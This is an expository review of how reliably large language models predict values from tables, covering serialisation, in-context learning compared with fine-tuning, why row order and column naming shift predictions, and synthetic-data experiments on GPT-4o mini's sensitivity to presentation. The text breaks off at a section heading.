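# Reliability of Large Language Models as Black-Box Data-Analysis Tools

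## What it means to use a language model as a prediction tool

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing which piece of text tends to come next, and it produces text one piece at a time. Most people use these models as chat assistants, but some also give them a table of past cases with known outcomes and ask them to predict the number for a new case. The model then replaces linear regression or another statistical method. Learning from example rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new rows is called *data fitting*.

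### One table, fitted twice

Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, a handout for a Stanford course on machine learning, lists the sizes and prices of houses in Portland, Oregon. Four of them are:

| Living area (square feet) | Bedrooms | Price (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2104 | 3 | 400 |
| 1600 | 3 | 330 |
| 2400 | 3 | 369 |
| 1416 | 2 | 232 |

Each row is one case, here a house. Each column is one recorded property, and price, the column to predict, is the *target*. Statisticians call the problem regression when the target is a number and classification when it is a category, such as "house" or "flat". These four rows are the *training data*. The handout has a fifth house, with 3,000 square feet, four bedrooms and a price of 540. If the analyst hides that price from the method and then compares it with the prediction, the fifth house serves as *test data*.

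Linear regression assumes that the price is a weighted sum of the other columns plus a constant. It picks the weights that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual prices, added up over the training rows, as small as possible. For the four houses that gives

$$\text{price} \approx -47.1 + 0.0584 \times \text{area} + 98.2 \times \text{bedrooms}$$

and for the fifth house a price of 521, which is 19 too low. Whether 19 is good depends on what a cruder method would have managed. Such a yardstick is a *baseline*, and the simplest one predicts the mean of the training prices every time. Here the mean is 333, which misses by 207.

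With many test rows, the usual summary is the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for row $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one. The "many" matters. Ng also fits a regression to all 47 houses in the full data set, and its weights put the fifth house at 472, a miss of 68, even though that house was among the 47. Judged on this one house, a regression on four rows beats a regression on 47. That is luck, and a single good prediction from a language model deserves the same suspicion.

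To put the same problem to a language model, the user first has to turn the table into text, a step called *serialisation*. One way is this:

```
Living area: 2104, Bedrooms: 3, Price: 400
Living area: 1600, Bedrooms: 3, Price: 330
Living area: 2400, Bedrooms: 3, Price: 369
Living area: 1416, Bedrooms: 2, Price: 232
Living area: 3000, Bedrooms: 4, Price:
```

The model continues the text, and if it writes 525, the prediction is 525. There are many other ways to write the same rows. The survey *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* (2024) lists JSON, HTML, lists of lists, and sentences such as "name is helen, age is 47". *TabLLM* (2022), an early attempt to classify table rows with a language model, compared nine formats on the grounds that such models are very sensitive to the details of their input.

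A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. While a regression computes a quantity and then prints it, a language model generates the printed number directly, one token at a time. To produce the number 0.1875, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has to generate four tokens in order: "0", ".", "187" and "5" (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025, *Robustness is Important*).

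Placing the example rows in the prompt, as above, is called *in-context learning*. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the examples have no effect once the conversation ends. The alternative, *fine-tuning*, trains the weights further on the example rows, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and produces a modified model for that one table. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027, but anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download.

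### Three uses that look alike

"Using AI to analyse the data" can mean several things, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

In *direct prediction*, the model's own output is the answer, as in the Portland prompt. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) defines a strict form of it called "pure inference mode", in which the model receives all the training and test rows in one message and generates its output in one pass, without tools, code execution, retrieval or fine-tuning. The definition excludes these additions because the measurement would then include their abilities as well as the model's.

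In *code-writing*, the language model writes a script that fits a conventional model, and the conventional model makes the predictions. The language model chooses the method, but the script does the arithmetic, and anyone can rerun it. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents 250 training rows and let them work on their own. The agents often wrote search programs and used the results, and in several cases they tried to download existing learning software.

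These two are easy to confuse because the same product may do either. *TopBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require prediction from a table, let models run code. DeepSeek's model loaded a statistics library and trained a predictor in over 60% of scenarios. When models did not train a predictor, they looked up rows or computed simple aggregates instead, and they did worse. A user cannot tell from the final figure alone which method the model used, and has to look for the script.

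In *labelling*, the model turns text into a column of data that a researcher then analyses by ordinary means. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a model assigns a policy topic to each bill in the United States Congress based on its description, and the researcher then relates topics to the sponsor's party. In the housing case, a model might record from the listing whether the kitchen is new. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) describes language models as better suited to extracting such features than to predicting the price. Wrong labels distort the researcher's estimates, so Ludwig and colleagues call for a small sample of carefully measured cases to correct for the errors.

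Direct prediction is the main subject here.

### Why people do it

People use language models for prediction mostly because they are convenient. The user doesn't have to train or tune a model, can ask in plain language, and can get an answer with only a handful of examples. The prompt can also include free text, such as a market report, alongside the figures. Liu and colleagues collect published examples. In one, the prompt tells the model to act as an estate agent and asks for the price of a property from its features and postcode, without giving any example sales. In others, researchers forecast a time series by writing it out as a string of digits, or predict operating figures for large, complex systems.

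Housing is again the best-documented case. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on homes in King County (in Washington State), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The standard prompt contained ten comparable properties. In King County, GPT-4o mini's average error was 19% of the true price, compared with 21% for averaging the prices of comparable homes selected in the same way and 14% for LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. In Beijing, the average error was 41% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for LightGBM.

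The language model gave usable estimates in some markets and poor ones in another, and the user would not have known which from the output. When asked for price ranges that should contain the true price 90% of the time, GPT-4o mini gave ranges that did so 36% of the time in King County and 1% of the time in Beijing. The researchers chose the ten examples by finding the nearest and most similar homes in the full training set, which had 12,914 sales in King County. A user with only ten sales would probably get worse estimates.

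An older source of optimism about direct prediction is *From Words to Numbers*, in which Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) called language models "capable" regressors. The researchers generated artificial tables from known formulas, put 50 example rows in the prompt under bare labels ("Feature 1", "Feature 2", "Output"), and asked for the output of row 51. They repeated this 100 times with fresh data. On a table with three columns, only one of which affected the target, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, against 0.12 for linear regression. Two popular tree-based methods, gradient boosting and random forests, had errors of 2.58 and 5.32. All the language models beat the crude baselines of predicting the mean or a randomly chosen earlier value.

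This is still a surprising result for a text predictor, but the conditions were favorable. The data had no noise. The weights ran from 0 to 100, so rounding the inputs to two decimals, as the researchers did, would by itself cause an error of roughly 0.12. Linear regression had therefore in effect recovered the formula, and Claude 3 Opus had nearly done so. Tree-based methods approximate a straight line with steps, which are coarse with only 50 rows, so beating them at their default settings on a linear problem is less impressive than it sounds. The language models also did well on several curved functions, but struggled when the target came from a randomly generated neural network.

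More recent models are more useful for prediction, at least when data are scarce. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with conventional methods and TabPFN, a model built for tables. They used 20 real tables from nine scientific fields. Their main score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for worse ones. With five example rows, the median $R^2$ was 0.35 for the language models and −0.08 for the three best competitors. With 100 rows, the medians were close, at 0.87 and 0.85.

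A score near zero is about what one should expect from a method given only five rows of unlabeled numbers in up to 30 columns. The language models also had the column names. A model trained on engineering texts has processed terms like "beam depth" and "shear force", and it can use that background when the rows alone give almost no basis for a prediction. But the background was not enough by itself, as the median $R^2$ was −0.34 when the models had column names and no example rows.

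Garnelo and Czarnecki reach a much more negative conclusion with a closely related model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 11 small classification tables, it did worse than simple conventional methods, and its performance fell as the number of columns grew. The two models are so close in age that progress between them is unlikely to explain the difference. The more likely causes are the tables and how the researchers posed the task. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for the classes of all the test rows at once, while the other group asked for a single number at a time. A general claim that language models can or cannot fit data would therefore not help someone with a particular table.

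### The black box

Anyone can reproduce the regression's 521 with a pocket calculator, because the formula contains only three numbers. A language model has billions of weights, and no single one represents the price of a square foot. The user therefore has no formula to inspect, which is the first sense in which the model is a *black box*. Asking the model for its reasons does not supply a formula, because the explanation is also generated text. Vacareanu and colleagues sometimes found that the rationale did not match the predicted number, and Garnelo and Czarnecki found stated decision rules that the model's own predictions did not follow.

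The model also often changes over time. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, the help page for an Excel formula that calls a language model from a cell, warns that results may change even when the inputs do not. It recommends ordinary formulas for any numerical task that needs accuracy or reproducibility. Suppliers also withdraw models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. Geerts and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used GPT-4o mini. An organisation that had validated its predictions on that model would have to validate a replacement. Downloadable models avoid this problem because the user can keep the file, but they are no easier to read as a formula than hosted ones.

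Ludwig and colleagues treat the model as a black box and ask what conditions its output must meet before anyone relies on it. That seems the right approach for tables too, and the Portland houses suggest starting with how the data are presented. The regression still gives 521 if the houses are listed in a different order, the bedrooms are put before the living area, or the rows are rewritten as JSON, because none of those choices enters its formula. The language model receives a different text each time, and Liu and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, found that edits of this sort can change its error substantially. Renaming a column is a harder case, because it leaves the numbers unchanged but may keep the model from using the knowledge that made it useful with only five rows.

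## Theory: why the order and wording of a table can change a prediction

Write $D$ for the example rows, $x$ for the new row and $f(D, x)$ for the prediction. A method is *invariant* to row order if

$$f(\pi D, x) = f(D, x)$$

for every reordering $\pi$ of the example rows, whatever the table and the new row. The same definition works for columns and file formats, with $\pi$ standing for the change in question. The equality is strict: a method that returns 521 for one order of the Portland houses and 522 for another does not have the property.

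### Why linear regression passes

Put the inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row per house and a column of ones for the constant, and put the prices in a vector $y$. Linear regression then chooses the weights

$$\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Reordering the houses multiplies $X$ and $y$ by a permutation matrix $P$, which is an identity matrix with its rows shuffled. Because $P^\top P = I$,

$$(PX)^\top (PX) = X^\top P^\top P X = X^\top X, \qquad (PX)^\top (Py) = X^\top y$$

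and the weights come out the same. Behind the algebra is ordinary addition. One entry of $X^\top X$ is the sum of the squared living areas, which for the four houses is 14,751,872 whichever house comes first.

Reordering the columns puts the weights in the same new order but leaves the prediction unchanged. If a permutation matrix $Q$ reorders the columns, the weights become $Q^\top \beta$ and the new house becomes $xQ$. Its predicted price is $xQQ^\top\beta = x\beta$, as before.

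Conventional methods that use random numbers in training, such as random forests, can still give slightly different predictions, but Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the randomness of the procedure.

### Why a left-to-right transformer does not

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vectors layer by layer. The central operation is *attention*, in which token $i$ receives a weighted sum of information from other tokens:

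$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes, and the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well two other vectors, computed from tokens $i$ and $j$, match. Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it, so up to this point order affects the model no more than it affects regression. Two other components make the model sensitive to order.

One reason the order of a table can change a prediction is that a language model uses the position of each token. It needs this information to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In a common scheme, the model rotates the vectors it uses to match tokens by an angle that depends on position, so the weight between two tokens depends on the distance between them. If the 2,104-square-foot house moves from the first line to the fourth, its price gets a different weight.

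The other is the *causal mask*, which restricts the sum to tokens at or before position $i$. The vectors for the first house therefore contain nothing about the other three, while those for the fourth house draw on all of them. Reversing the list swaps these roles. The last token of the prompt can draw on every row in either order, but reversing the list changes the vectors for those rows. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) identifies the mask as the core mechanism in a related case, where a question and its answer options come before the passage they refer to, so the option tokens cannot draw on the passage.

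Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced the effect inside three small models that handle images and text. They asked multiple-choice questions with four options and tried all 24 orders of the options. Before the first attention step, the models' answer probabilities did not vary with order at all. A small variation appeared at the output of that step, and by the last layer of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was about 70 times larger. The researchers then tied the positions, the mask or both to the content of the options, so that reordering the options no longer altered them. For LLaVA the results were:

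| Positions | Mask | Questions with the same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 49% |
| Tied to content | Normal | 20% |
| Normal | Tied to content | 27% |
| Tied to content | Tied to content | 96% |

Changing only one of the two made the problem worse, perhaps because they had always agreed during training. Changing both nearly eliminated the inconsistency, but average accuracy fell from 39% to 32%.

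Rounding can explain the last few per cent. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digits. Cheng and colleagues tested a related design, which also blocked attention between the options, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. At the usual 16-bit precision, 93% of questions had a consistent answer. This rose to 100% when they either switched to 32 bits or forced the additions into a fixed order. Neither change helped in the unmodified model. Although the questions involved pictures, text-only models use the same kind of attention.

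Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, attribute order sensitivity to position information alone. They trained small transformers on sequences of zeros and ones. Without position information, the variance of the predictions across orders was around $10^{-16}$, which is effectively zero. With any of four common schemes for encoding position, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. But these networks were built to be invariant to order once position information was removed, which a causal mask would have prevented, so the experiment cannot rule out the mask as another cause. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that causal transformers can infer position without being given it. This is possible because each token's sum covers only that token and those before it, so the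 number of tokens in the sum depends on position.

GPT-4o outputs 0.1875 as four tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose that after "0." the model gives "187" a probability of 50.5% and "412" a probability of 49.5%. A program that always takes the most likely token will print a number near 0.19. If reordering the table moves one percentage point from the first token to the second, the program will print a number near 0.41. A small change in token probabilities can therefore change the prediction a lot, or not at all if one token is far more likely than the rest.

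The architecture does not guarantee that predictions stay the same when the order changes, but the effect can be small. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a causal model on a logistic regression task and found that order had almost no effect. Predictions from ten permuted versions of the same prompt differed by 0.0002 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, compared with a distance of 0.005 from the ideal prediction. The effect has to be measured for each model and task, however. In a general-purpose model, attention weights were uneven across rows, as discussed with the experiments on synthetic data.

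### Which changes should leave a prediction alone

Invariance is only worth demanding where the change really is irrelevant. Changes of presentation fall into three classes:

| Class | Examples | What to expect of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly irrelevant | Row order, column order, file format | No change |
| Information-bearing | Column names, category labels, units | Change is legitimate if the wording was informative |
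| Slightly lossy | Rounding | Change no larger than the lost digits can explain |

Two analysts who receive the Portland table in different row orders have the same evidence. If they use the same method but predict different prices, something other than the evidence must have caused the difference. Predictions in the first class must therefore be identical.

Column names can be evidence. A predictor can infer from "Bedrooms" that the price probably rises with the column, but it can infer nothing from "X2". Replacing meaningful names or labels with neutral codes, called *masking*, therefore makes the problem harder, and even an ideal predictor would often answer it differently. Liu and colleagues count renaming as a *task-irrelevant variation*, their term for a change that leaves the prediction problem the same. That is right for their experiment, which used synthetic data and changed "X0"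 to "First_Variable", but it would be wrong for a change from "Living area" to "X0".

Converting a column of areas from square feet to square metres and relabelling it preserves the information in the table, whereas deleting "square feet" from the heading removes some. Predictions should therefore be the same after the conversion, apart from rounding. This holds for linear regression, because the weight on area grows by the same factor of 10.76 by which the areas shrink. Language models are not the only methods that can lack this invariance. The predictions of a nearest-neighbour method can also change unless the analyst first puts the columns on a common scale, because the method uses distances between rows, and a column of smaller numbers contributes less to those distances.

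Row order, too, is irrelevant only if it has no meaning. If the houses are listed in order of sale and prices are rising, the later rows are more useful for predicting the next sale. Recording the sale date in a column makes the order redundant. Chlon and colleagues show that tracking position across examples can be unhelpful in one task and essential in another. They restarted the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Where order carried no meaning, this cut the variance across orders by a factor of about 21 and raised the loss (the penalty for poor probabilities) only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where it mattered which example came first, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

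We can calculate how much change in a prediction is acceptable after rounding. Liu and colleagues cut their inputs from 15 decimal places to 10. Their target was a weighted sum of ten columns, plus a little noise, with weights between 0 and 1. Rounding moves each input by at most $5 \times 10^{-11}$, so the weighted sum can move by at most $5 \times 10^{-10}$. If the predictions change in the second decimal place, the lost digits cannot be the reason. Coarser rounding can reduce accuracy, as it did in the test by Vacareanu and colleagues.

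### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A Bayesian statistician starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the possible rules behind the data, and updates it as rows come in. Several researchers have proposed that in-context learning does something similar. If it did so exactly, row order could not change the prediction, and the model's uncertainty would have a clear interpretation. Users can test consequences of this proposal without seeing inside the model.

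The main one is *exchangeability*: the model must give a whole sequence of rows the same probability in any order,

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$. By a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a sequence that can continue indefinitely has this property exactly when it behaves like independent draws from some unknown rule $\theta$ with a prior over $\theta$. For rows whose order means nothing, exact Bayesian prediction therefore requires exchangeability.

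Exchangeability in turn implies the *martingale property*:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } k \geq 1$$

Informally, if a model invents further rows and then conditions on them, its prediction must on average stay the same, because invented rows add no information. For example, if a coin's probability of heads has a uniform prior and the first toss is heads, the predicted probability of heads on any later toss is 2/3. If the model then invents a second toss, its prediction for the third rises to 3/4 if the invented toss is heads and falls to 1/2 if it is tails. The average is $\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$, which equals the original prediction.

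Invariance alone does not guarantee this property. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. A model predicts 0 with probability 1/3 at each of the first two steps, regardless of earlier outcomes. At the third step, it predicts 0 with a probability equal to the average of the first two outcomes. Swapping those outcomes does not change the prediction, so the model is invariant. But if the first outcome is 1, the probability of a 0 is 1/3 at the second step and, on average, 5/6 at the third. An early version of the paper by Chlon and colleagues treated the two properties as equivalent, but this example shows that they are not.

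Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model 20 to 100 observations, such as coin tosses or draws from a bell curve, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether these drifted further than a true Bayesian model's would by chance. On coin tosses, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, though GPT-4 failed at two of the three coin biases. Failures were more frequent when the continuation was twice as long as the data. On bell-curve data with a mean of −1, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 failed even at the short length, but GPT-3.5's values varied less than any Bayesian model with the correct bell curve would allow.

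Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That is hard to dispute for exact Bayesian prediction, but it is less relevant to a user with a table. Small errors accumulate over a long continuation (a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps), while a user who wants to predict one price needs only one step. The researchers also reshuffled the observations for every continuation, so their drift test did not measure how reshuffling changes a single prediction. The models they tested are now several generations old.

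In a reply, Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how far the models' predictions, averaged over orderings, lie from the Bayesian ones. For coin-like data, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were very close to the Bayesian reference, differing by 0.011 bits with four examples and 0.002 bits with 256, where zero means identical. Chlon and colleagues also tested small regression problems, which are closer to data fitting, using only single-digit values. With 100 example rows in one order, the gap was 0.13 bits for one input column and 0.32 bits for two.

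The two papers are compatible. The models' predictions are not exactly Bayesian, but in simple problems they are close to Bayesian on average. However, a user who sends one prompt gets a prediction from one ordering rather than an average, and results from problems with one or two columns of single digits are weak evidence about how a model will handle a table with ten columns.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. In their illustrative case, the probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Adding five independently drawn answers at the start reduced the drift, but this did not guarantee better calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, the same step raised Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error, the gap between stated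 probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.13 to 0.20.

### Averaging over orderings

If one ordering is arbitrary, an obvious remedy is to run several and average the predictions. Let $\bar{f}(D, x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\pi D, x)]$ be the average over random orderings, and let $L$ be a loss that is convex in the prediction, as squared and absolute error both are. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Hence, for a true value $y$,

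$$L(\bar{f}(D, x),\, y) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f(\pi D, x),\, y)\big]$$

This holds for every test row, so it holds for the mean over all of them. For squared error the gain has an exact size:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f(\pi D, x) - y)^2\big] = (\bar{f}(D, x) - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\pi\big[f(\pi D, x)\big]$$

Averaging removes the second term, the variance across orderings, but leaves the first, so any error that all orderings share remains. Suppose a language model predicts a price of 500 for the fifth Portland house under one ordering and 560 under another, when the actual price is 540. The predictions miss by 40 and 20, or 30 on average, while their average, 530, misses by only 10. If the predictions had been 480 and 500, both too low, the average miss and the miss of the averaged prediction would both have been 50.

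In at least one test, most of the model's errors seem to be shared across orderings, so averaging over orderings corrects few of them. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 general-knowledge questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. Averaging the probabilities across orders lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 70%. Of the 359 questions that the average got wrong, 319 were wrong under every ordering. When the researchers shuffled passages of evidence instead of examples, the benefit of averaging was about ten times as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama 3.1 8B, so it also depends on the model.

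The inequality compares the average with a typical ordering, so some particular ordering may still do better. It does not apply to the share of cases classified correctly, which is not a convex loss. If a model is right under two orderings out of five, a single random ordering is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote over all five is always wrong. Averaging a handful of orderings also does not make predictions exactly invariant to order. Ten rows have 3,628,800 orders, and averaging a random sample of 16 still leaves a quarter of the original standard deviation while requiring 16 times as many model calls. Where order carries meaning, averaging also discards that information.

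A user can achieve exact invariance to row order with a single prompt by sorting the rows by a fixed rule before writing them out, since every ordering of the table then produces the same text. This satisfies the definition of invariance but does not make the predictions more accurate, and a different sorting rule might give a different answer.

A constant predictor, such as the mean baseline, is invariant to the order of the rows and columns, the file format and the column names. A language model that ignored its examples and always printed the same number would likewise pass every reordering test. Such a predictor can still be inaccurate. On one of Liu and colleagues' synthetic data sets, the mean baseline had a mean absolute error of 1.53, against 0.08 for linear regression.

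## Experiments on synthetic data: how presentation alone changes the error

Predicting the mean ignores the ten input columns and gives an error of 1.53, while linear regression gives 0.08 because it assumes the correct form of the rule that generated the data. Liu and colleagues measured where the errors of two language models fall between these values, and then how much each model's error changes when only the presentation of the data changes.

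### The data and the models

One equation generates every target value:

$$Y = \beta_0 X_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_9 X_9 + \varepsilon$$

The weights $\beta_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and are the same for every row, and $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. In one version of the table, the ten inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the other, they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose values are never negative and occasionally large. Each version has 4,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows.

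A model may predict values in a public table correctly because it saw the table during training. It cannot have seen random numbers that a researcher has just generated, so it has to work from the examples. The equation used to generate the data also determines the lowest average error a method can expect to achieve. Linear regression had an average error of 0.079, about what normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cause by itself, so no method can do much better.

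The main model was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For in-context learning, the prompt described the task, listed 10, 20 or 500 examples in sentences beginning "A data point has X0", and gave a single test row whose target the model had to predict. For fine-tuning, the researchers sent all 4,000 training rows to OpenAI's service. They also tested Llama 3 8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, with 10 and 20 examples in the prompt. They set both models to output the most likely token every time, which removes most of the randomness.

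### Accuracy before any change

The mean absolute errors, with the data in their original form, were:

| Method | Example rows | Normal inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4,000 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,000 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.557 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o mini, in context | 10 | 0.925 | 0.875 |
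| GPT-4o mini, in context | 20 | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o mini, in context | 500 | 0.932 | 0.783 |
| Mean of the training targets | 4,000 | 1.533 | 1.587 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini came close to linear regression and easily beat two popular conventional methods. With in-context learning, its error was 39% to 51% lower than the mean baseline's, which Liu and colleagues consider respectable for so few examples.

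That judgement seems generous. Regression had 4,000 rows and the prompts had at most 500, but regression does not need that many here. For normal inputs and this much noise, a standard formula gives it an expected error of about 0.12 with 20 rows and 0.08 with 500. GPT-4o mini's error was 0.93 both times. Since 480 more examples made no difference, the model is probably not doing anything equivalent to estimating ten weights. In the in-context results below, the model had therefore learned the rule only in part.

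### Five changes of presentation

The researchers then made five changes, one at a time. They renamed the columns from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. They shuffled the columns, using the same new order in every row. They rounded the inputs from 15 decimal places to 10. They rewrote the sentences as JSON. Finally, they reversed the order of the examples in the prompt or, for fine-tuning, used a different random seed, which changed the order of the training rows.

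Their measure of prediction sensitivity is the relative change in average error:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{MAE}_{\text{base}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{change}}|}{\text{MAE}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

For GPT-4o mini and normal inputs, it came to:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Column order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
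| Rounding | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| JSON format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Row order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

With exponential inputs, renaming the columns changed the error by 82% with 10 examples, 40% with 20 and 6% with 500. Reversing the examples changed it by 69%, 32% and 2%.

The formula takes an absolute value, so the percentage does not show whether the predictions got better or worse. The error before renaming was 0.8749, and 82% of that is 0.718, so the error after renaming was either 0.157 or 1.593. An error of 0.157 would nearly match the fine-tuned model, which is not credible with ten examples, because ten rows cannot determine ten weights and a constant. The error therefore almost certainly rose to 1.593. The mean baseline's error on the same data was 1.587, so by this measure, changing "X0" to "First_Variable" eliminated all of GPT-4o mini's gain from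 the examples.

A percentage can also make a small change look large. The 24% change for JSON after fine-tuning is the highest in its column, but the original error was 0.122, so the error changed by only 0.03. Renaming the columns with ten normal examples gave a similar percentage, 26%, but changed the error by 0.24, about eight times as much. It is also unclear whether JSON raised the error to 0.151 or lowered it to 0.093.

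Rounding shows the effect of presentation most clearly. With 20 normal examples, rounding from 15 decimals to 10 changed the average error by about 0.05, a hundred million times more than losing those digits could cause. But rounding also shortens the text. If the model reads digits in groups of three, as in the earlier GPT-4o example, 15 decimals take five tokens and 10 take four, so every number in the prompt becomes shorter and everything after it shifts position.

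The table gives a user little basis for predicting how a change in presentation will affect the error. More examples reduced the effect of renaming columns for exponential inputs but not for normal ones. Fine-tuning made the model much less sensitive to column names but more sensitive to the file format. The effect of combining two changes was also hard to predict. With exponential inputs and ten examples, shuffling the columns and switching to JSON together changed the error by 8.4%, six times as much as shuffling alone. With 20 examples, the combination changed it by 1.5%, less than a fifth of the 8.6% change from shuffling alone.

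For comparison, a random forest's error moved by 0.15% or less under such changes. Of the 20 figures in the table for GPT-4o mini, 17 are larger than that.

### Checking against reruns

GPT-4o mini can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even when it always outputs the most likely token. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. If "123" and "124" have exactly the same score, the software may pick either. The *noise floor* is how much predictions differ between identical runs, and a change of presentation matters only if it moves predictions by more than that.

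To measure the floor, the researchers ran every setting a second time without changing anything. Each test row $x$ then had three predictions: $f_1(x)$ from the first run, $f_2(x)$ from the rerun and $f'(x)$ from the run with the change. They compared

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = |f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{change}} = |f_1(x) - f'(x)|$$

If the model initially predicts 2.10 for a row, then 2.11 on the rerun and 2.60 after the columns are renamed, the two differences from the initial prediction are 0.01 and 0.50. A one-sided paired t-test subtracts the first difference from the second for each of the 1,000 test rows and checks whether the average result is further above zero than chance would likely produce.

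Five changes, four settings and two distributions gave 40 comparisons. In 38 of them, the change moved predictions significantly more than the rerun did, at the 0.001 level. The two exceptions were renaming (p = 0.036) and rounding (p = 0.064), both with fine-tuning on normally distributed inputs.

This rules out rerun noise and also shows a weakness in the sensitivity formula. With 20 normal examples, shuffling the columns changed the average error by only 0.08%, yet this is one of the 38 comparisons in which individual predictions clearly changed. Predictions must have improved for some rows and worsened for others, with little net effect on the average. An analyst who looked only at average error would have concluded that column order did not matter. Experiments on 2026 models measure the changes row by row.

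With 1,000 rows, even a small excess over the noise floor is statistically significant in this test, so a low p-value is evidence that an effect exists, not that it is large. A rerun also doesn't show what would have happened with a different ten examples. The 82% comes from one simulated table and one set of new names, and another draw might have given 30% or 120%. The same researchers repeated their test of TabPFN on 100 simulated data sets. Doing the same for GPT-4o mini could have made its figures much more reliable.

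### Telling the model to ignore the order

A user might hope to solve the problem by explaining it. Liu and colleagues added a sentence after the examples telling the model that they were "not in any particular order". The errors with exponential inputs were:

| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| Reversed order | 1.480 | 1.019 | 0.798 |
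| Reversed order, with the sentence | 1.260 | 0.950 | 0.853 |

The instruction recovered about a third of the lost accuracy with 10 or 20 examples but reduced accuracy with 500. This is roughly what one would expect, because an instruction adds tokens to the prompt but does not remove the causal mask or the position information.

However, the researchers added the sentence only to the reversed prompt before comparing it with the original, so the two prompts differed in wording as well as order. The extra sentence is itself a change of presentation, and the rise in error from 0.798 to 0.853 with 500 examples may have nothing to do with order. A cleaner test would put the sentence in both prompts and check whether the gap between the two orders shrinks. Even so, the sentence hardly solves the problem, since the reversed prompt still gave an error of 1.26 where the original gave 0.87.

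### Attention by position

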